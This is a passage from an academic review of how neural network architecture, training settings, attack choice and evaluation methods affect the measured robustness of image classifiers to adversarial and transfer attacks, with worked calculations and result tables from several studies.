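In *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and Jin (2021) used a much wider set of operations, consisting of the DARTS operations plus a 7×7 separable convolution. They evolved normal and reduction cells to minimize both clean error and error under attack. The search tested each candidate against one of five attacks, picked at random. Four were white-box, and the fifth transferred FGSM examples from VGG-19. To make scores comparable across attacks, Liu and Jin standardized each candidate's error using the mean and standard deviation of the errors of 18 hand-made networks under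 the same attack.

After adversarial training, their best CIFAR-10 network kept 66.20% accuracy under the transfer attack, compared with 59.05% for a version of ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was similar, at 82.82% and 83.54%. They also report 56.75% for WideResNet-34, but that network's other results need checking because its accuracies under FGSM (53.57%) and 20-step PGD (47.10%) are identical to those Guo and colleagues had published for the smaller WideResNet-28-10.

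Including a transfer attack in the search score made no visible difference to transfer resistance. After identical short training runs, the four winners of the five-attack search averaged 43.0% under the transfer attack, as did three winners of a search scored only on white-box FGSM. The winner of an accuracy-only search reached 42.1%. Liu and Jin don't report parameter counts, so their results don't show whether robust winners are larger.

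### Whether computation explains the disagreement over size

The papers on two related searches, DSARA and ARNAS, argue that parameter count and computation both affect robustness, and that this explains why studies of parameters alone contradict one another. Ou, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe DSARA in *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*. The search uses different cell designs in different parts of the network, and they conclude that accurate and robust networks tend to have very different structures near the input and near the output.

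The number of parameters is not always proportional to the amount of computation. A 3×3 convolution with C input and C output channels has 9C² weights, but it uses each weight at every position, so on channels of height H and width W it needs 9C²HW multiplications. Many networks double the channels whenever they halve the height and width. A convolution after such a change has four times as many weights as one before it but needs the same number of multiplications. In a wide ResNet with three equal stages, the last stage holds about three quarters of the weights but does only a third of the computation.

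This explains one earlier result well. The most robust of Huang and colleagues' 125 wide ResNets had about half the parameters of the standard design, but it needed roughly an eighth more computation because it had 17 blocks instead of 15.

Other results from the same study count against the argument that more parameters or computation make a network more robust. The network with the narrowed last stage was more robust than the standard design, although it had fewer parameters and, by the formula above, needed about 72% of the computation. Its half-width version was more robust than the much larger WRN-34-12 while using about an eighth of the computation.

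Networks of similar size and computation can still differ greatly in robustness. Geraeinejad and colleagues' matched pair needed 32.22 and 34.22 million FLOPs, and the network with less computation and fewer parameters was 5.6 points more robust. In Jung and colleagues' collection, 408 networks of equal size also need nearly equal computation, because every convolution in a cell works on channels of the same size. Their adversarial accuracy still varies widely.

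Considering computation as well as parameter count may improve the prediction, but it doesn't reconcile the findings by itself. The argument is also hard to refute unless it specifies how much each quantity counts, because when one network has more parameters and another needs more computation, either result would fit the argument.

### Selecting against a fixed set of attacks

A network chosen for its score on fixed examples may fail on new ones, and one reason is luck. Suppose a search tries 1,000 equally robust networks on 2,812 independent examples. The sampling error of an accuracy near 58% is 0.9 points, so the best-scoring network would typically score about three points above its true accuracy. With the robustness reward, Vargas and Kotyan gained five points on their stored examples, so luck could account for much of the gain. For Geraeinejad and colleagues' 9,791 examples and 800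 candidates, the same calculation gives an overestimate of about 1.2 points, or somewhat more if several examples came from the same photograph.

The other reason is specialisation. The search may favour networks whose gradients happen to differ from those of the source models, and a larger set of examples doesn't prevent this if they all come from the same sources and attacks. Vargas and Kotyan recognised the risk of selecting against a single attack, so they used several kinds of perturbation and several budgets. The winners of RoCo-NAS did better than their counterparts under white-box attacks that the search had not used, which is some evidence that they had not merely specialised. Operiano and colleagues' evolved networks did less well when the attack changed. In their smaller experiment, a hand-made network trained with the misalignment term resisted transferred FGSM examples better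 than either evolved network. They suggest this was because the search had used PGD.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, consider examples made in advance an insufficient measure and attack each candidate directly. They trained candidates on clean pictures only, so that any robustness would come from the architecture, and used white-box FGSM because a stronger attack would have left almost every candidate near zero. The score was

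$$F=\frac{17\,CA}{C+16A}$$

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified pictures that survive the attack. At the winner's values, 87.49% and 33.25%, one point of C is worth about as much as 2.3 points of A.

The search began with a hand-coded copy of NSGA-Net and could change the number of layers, their filters, the pooling and the connections. The winning network fits the 2021 hypothesis better than any other in this section. It has 26.72 million parameters, eight times as many as NSGA-Net, and combines convolutions, average and max pooling, and skip connections. Its size isn't clear evidence that robustness requires many parameters, because the score didn't penalise size and mutations added or copied layers more often than they removed them. The networks could therefore have grown without any benefit.

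Valentim and colleagues then trained each design ten times with longer schedules. The table gives, in per cent, accuracy on clean images and, for each attack, the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after the attack. The attacks in the last two rows limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value.

| Attack | NSGA-Net, ordinary | NERO-Net, ordinary | NSGA-Net, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
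|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55 | 93.47 | 84.89 | 84.08 |
| FGSM | 39.73 | 47.88 | 64.93 | 60.09 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.13 | 50.75 | 44.69 |
| AutoAttack | – | – | 47.13 | 40.40 |
| Euclidean PGD | 0.28 | 8.69 | 64.45 | 72.83 |
| Euclidean AutoAttack | – | – | 60.79 | 70.98 |

With ordinary training, the larger network scores eight points higher under the attack used in the search, but PGD defeats both networks almost completely. Attacking candidates directly therefore didn't prevent specialisation. After adversarial training, the larger network is less robust to per-pixel changes but more robust to Euclidean ones. Valentim and colleagues suggest that it needs its own training schedule, which they have not yet tested. Within AutoAttack, the Square Attack lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points beyond the gradient attacks that ran before it, so these results don't show how either network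 would perform against a query attack alone.

In *ResNet-GA*, Wang, Liao and Liu (2026) evolve the blocks of a ResNet separately for each dataset and type of attack, and report better robustness than standard baselines. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming would need evidence from attacks and source models that the search never used. Of these searches, Operiano and colleagues' came closest to providing that evidence for transfer attacks, with a test on four new source models.

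## What else differs when architectures differ

Two networks with different architectures usually also differ in clean accuracy, training and input image size, and the gap in their adversarial accuracy depends on the attack. Any of these factors can create a gap unrelated to complexity, and some have much larger effects than architecture.

### Clean accuracy

Suppose network A classifies 95% of unaltered pictures correctly and network B 75%, and an attack makes each lose 20% of its correct predictions. A's accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% and B's to 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%, a 16-point gap that comes entirely from their different accuracy on unaltered pictures.

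Some attack success rates have the same problem. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* counts every adversarial example that the target misclassifies, including pictures it would have misclassified anyway. By that measure, the attack succeeds on 24% of pictures against A and 40% against B. Djilani and colleagues count changed predictions instead, so errors on clean pictures don't automatically count as successes. But a change from one wrong answer to another still counts, and B has five times as many pictures where this can happen.

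A common remedy is to test only pictures that every network classifies correctly, so that all of them start at 100% on the same pictures. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500 such pictures. Leaving out the harder pictures can favour the more accurate network. Suppose network A classifies correctly everything that network B does, plus another 20% of the pictures, which are harder. Under attack, A still classifies correctly 90% of the shared pictures and 42.5% of the harder ones. Both networks keep 80% of their correct predictions overall, but on the shared pictures A scores 90% and B 80%. Adding one weak network to the comparison also changes the set of test pictures for all the others.

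How many networks an adversarial example fools depends a good deal on the image it was made from. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The share of networks each example fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the examples, but only 0.02 on average among examples made from the same image.

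Comparing networks of similar clean accuracy avoids most of the problem. Hwang and colleagues compared 69 networks whose clean accuracies lay within four points of one another. If each network lost 20% of its correct predictions, their adversarial accuracies would differ by at most 3.2 points.

### Training settings and random seeds

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 many times, changing one setting at a time, such as the learning rate (the size of each weight update), weight decay, or the batch size (the number of images used per update). The transfer attack combined ten source models trained with default settings, and the query attack was the Square Attack with 500 queries. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

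| Setting changed | Clean | Transfer attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (learning rate 0.1) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Weight decay 0.000004 instead of 0.0005 | 87 | 41 | 26 |
| Batch size 2,048 instead of 128 | 91 | 27 | 28 |

Cutting the learning rate a thousandfold, to the lowest value tested, raised accuracy under the transfer attack by 48 points without changing the architecture. That cut is extreme, however, and a tenfold cut raised accuracy only to 1%. In the earlier comparison of ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers, the deeper target gained only 3 to 8 points, though under a different attack.

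These experiments also show how much results vary when nothing about the network changes. Four of them include the default settings, and accuracy under Square Attack with those settings was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. An eight-point gap between two architectures in a test like this could therefore be chance. Accuracy against transferred attacks also varied erratically with weight decay. It was 27% at a weight decay of 0.000002, 41% at 0.000004 and 18% at 0.000008.

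With ordinary settings, the random seed affects transfer less than the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *TREND* (2020) reports that the number of examples that transferred hardly varied among ten copies of each of three networks, trained from different seeds. Examples made on networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent transferred well to networks trained with the Adam optimiser, but not the other way round. Katzir and Elovici stress that the starting weights can decide whether a particular example transfers. This is compatible with the *TREND* result on seeds, because differences in individual examples can average out over many pictures.

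The effect of data augmentation (training on cropped, recoloured or mixed pictures) is harder to isolate. The training methods Hwang and colleagues compared on ResNet-50 differed in augmentation, labels and supervision all at once. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* notes that newer downloadable ResNet weights, trained with stronger augmentation, are more robust. Two studies of ResNet-50 may therefore have tested networks with different resistance.

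Training length also varies with other settings. Zimmer and Karame ended training early when a network stopped improving, so changing the learning rate could also change how long it trained. The settings they recommended took 41 epochs on average, compared with 186 for the defaults.

Giving every architecture identical settings removes these differences, but it may favour the design the settings were first chosen for. A fairer test would tune each design by the same procedure and train several copies of it. Researchers can also control the properties that training changes. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) paired networks with similar gradient sizes to measure the effect of alignment alone. It trained them without augmentation, which can act as a defence.

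### Adversarial training

In the 2026 version of *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues report that the success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against an adversarially trained defence from 2020. The two figures seem to come from different architectures, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. When both models are ResNet-50s, the rate falls by nearly the same amount, from 90.11% to 2.92%.

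Architecture had a much smaller effect than adversarial training. Success rates this close to zero can't differ by much, so ratios give a fairer comparison. Adversarial training cut LGV's success rate against ResNet-50 by a factor of about 31, while the highest success rate among the three adversarially trained ResNets was only 1.3 times the lowest.

The same holds for the Square Attack, whose success rates are further from zero. Adversarial training cut its success rate against ResNet-50 from 79.04% to 16.06%, a factor of about five. The rate fell by a factor of only 1.4 from the smallest adversarially trained ResNet to the largest. A comparison that mixes ordinary and adversarially trained networks therefore mainly measures the effect of adversarial training.

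### Source, attack strength and budget

The choice of source model can reverse a ranking. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial examples on four small ImageNet designs and tested them on eight larger ones. They used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each design, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in per cent.

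| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88 | 48.09 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58 | 13.16 |

The adversarially trained targets did better than the ordinary ones against attacks from ordinary sources, but worse against attacks from adversarially trained sources. Gradient alignment probably explains the reversal. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the gradients of adversarially trained targets aligned better with those of adversarially trained sources, even when the architectures were very different. Unequal clean accuracy can't explain the reversal, because the targets are the same in both comparisons.

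The two studies disagree about ordinary targets. In Awad and colleagues' tests, adversarially trained sources worked better against these too. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, an ordinary source beat an adversarially trained one by 35 points on average against an ordinary ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues used a budget of only 4/255, and their adversarially trained sources were among the strongest available, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

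A more robust source model also does not always produce adversarial examples that transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no consistent link between a defended source's white-box robustness and how well its examples transferred to other defended CIFAR-10 networks. The correlations for nine attacks were between −0.5 and 0.5. However, the test used only ten sources, so it could have missed a moderate link.

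A stronger attack from the same source model can also remove the differences between targets. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* gives success rates for many attacks made on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table lists the success rates of five of them, in per cent.

| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (repeated FGSM steps) | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 |
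| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 |
| PI-FGSM (spreads changes to nearby pixels) | 74.9 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| DEM (averages over resized copies) | 93.1 | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| OPS (also varies the source model) | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 |

MI-FGSM fools Inception-v3 16 points less often than MobileNet-v2. DEM fools Inception-v3 slightly more often, though the difference is within sampling error for 1,000 pictures, and OPS fools all three networks almost every time. A researcher who used only MI-FGSM could conclude that Inception's more varied blocks protect it. VGG-16 has by far the most parameters of the three and is the easiest to fool under every attack in the table.

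A simpler reason the budget can change which network ranks higher is that the perturbation needed to fool a network can vary between pictures. Suppose an attack needs a change of 3/255 to fool network A on half its pictures and 12/255 on the other half, while network B always takes 6/255. At a budget of 4/255, A's accuracy is 50% and B's is 100%. At 8/255, A's is still 50%, but B's falls to 0%. Testing at a single budget can't reveal this reversal, so plots of accuracy against budget are useful.

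In practice, rankings don't always change with perturbation size. Djilani and colleagues found that the broad order of their defences stayed the same at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that results at 16/255, a common choice in transfer studies, can overestimate how well attacks transfer, because the choice of source model alone can produce high success rates.

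### Why transfer and query attacks can disagree

In Zimmer and Karame's experiments, lowering the learning rate improved resistance to transfer attacks but reduced resistance to the Square Attack. On ImageNet, for example, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20% and cut accuracy under the Square Attack from 34% to 12%, while clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

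Their explanation is smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradient changes from one input to the next. They argue that a less smooth target is harder to attack by transfer. They bound the probability of transfer by a sum of two terms, one for each network, and the target's term is

$$\frac{\xi}{L_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\sigma\varepsilon^{2}}$$

Here ξ is the target's average loss, L_min is the smallest loss it assigns to any wrong label, B is an upper bound on its gradient size, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients. The curvature σ is large when the target is not smooth.

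The formula supports only part of their argument. A larger σ shrinks the denominator and raises the bound, so roughness alone doesn't protect the target. Lower alignment S does reduce the bound, and Zimmer and Karame measured a drop in alignment at low learning rates. The median cosine with a source trained at the default rate was about 0.25 for targets with high learning rates and close to zero for those with the lowest.

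For a query attack, they use a lower bound on the length of the change that fools the target:

$$\|\delta\|\ge\frac{c}{\|g\|}-\frac{2\sigma c^{2}}{\|g\|^{3}}$$

where g is the target's gradient and c is the rise in loss needed to cause an error. High curvature lowers this bound, so a smaller change may be enough. The formula contains no alignment term, so low alignment doesn't help here.

The trade-off isn't strict. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings and found one that gave ResNet-18 51% accuracy under transfer attacks, 30% under the Square Attack and 87% on clean images. Architecture can also affect the two kinds of resistance differently, as it did among Djilani and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNets.

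### Picture size and resizing

Before training, a network's sensitivity grows in proportion to the width of its input images. A network that takes images 299 pixels wide, such as Inception-v3, should therefore start about 1.33 times as sensitive as one that takes images 224 pixels wide, whatever operations it uses.

Resizing images between source and target can hide this effect by weakening the attack. Suppose the attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255, up or down, and the target halves the image's width and height by averaging 2×2 blocks. The full 8/255 remains if all four changes in a block have the same sign, but the changes cancel if two go up and two go down. If the signs are random, the remaining change has an average magnitude of 3/255. A target with a different input size from the source can therefore look robust when resizing has removed much of the attack.

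Djilani and colleagues cite a finding that attacks can be seven times less effective when they ignore the target's preprocessing, and that attacks designed for that preprocessing easily regain their effectiveness. A fair comparison would train every network at the same image size, or include the resizing step when computing the source network's gradients.

Resizing may also have affected the similarity scores of the 69 ImageNet networks. Hwang and colleagues left out networks with inputs below 200 or above 300 pixels, but they still had to resize adversarial examples to transfer them between some pairs. When they sorted the networks into ten groups by how well attacks transferred, input size was among the five most characteristic features of six groups. Networks with the same input size may share weaknesses, or attacks may transfer better between them because resizing doesn't damage the adversarial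 examples.

### Measures of complexity that rise together

Parameters, depth and computation usually increase together, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of another. For example, between Djilani and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the parameter count grows by a factor of 2.2, the depth increases from 18 to 50 layers, computation roughly doubles, and the blocks gain 1×1 convolutions. The Square Attack's success rate is 4.5 points lower on ResNet-50. From ResNet-50 to WideResNet-50-2, the parameter count grows by a factor of 2.7 while the depth stays the same, and the success rate falls by only one point. Depth or the new block may therefore matter more than parameters, but three networks are too few to establish this.

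Statistical adjustment works poorly when the measures are this closely linked. In a regression on two measures with correlation r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the measures were uncorrelated. At r = 0.9 the factor is 5.3, so a study needs about five times as many networks for the same precision.

Operation diversity counts the types of operation in a cell without measuring their proportions or positions. Take two DARTS-style cells, A and B, each with four 3×3 separable convolutions, two max poolings and two skip connections. In A, each convolution takes the output of the one before it. In B, all four take the cell's input and run in parallel. A third cell, C, has one convolution, one max pooling and six skip connections. The comparison below assumes 64 channels, which gives each convolution 4,672 weights.

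| Cell | Operation types | Weights | Convolutions in a row | Effective types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 18,688 | 4 | 2.83 |
| B | 3 | 18,688 | 1 | 2.83 |
| C | 3 | 4,672 | 1 | 2.09 |

A and B have equal counts of everything, including computation, but a picture passes through four convolutions in a row in A and only one in B. This arrangement could affect robustness. Among cells of equal size in Jung and colleagues' collection, many of the most robust had their two convolutions in a row.

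The last column allows for how often each type occurs. It borrows a measure that ecologists use for species,

$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where p_i is the share of operations that belong to type i. D equals the number of types when all are equally common and falls towards 1 when one dominates. It separates C from A, but no measure based on proportions can separate A from B.

Widening C to about 132 channels would match it to A in size. Its single convolution would have 18,612 weights and need nearly the same amount of computation as A's four convolutions. But the two cells would then differ in width as well as depth, so comparing them still would not isolate the effect of the mix of operations.
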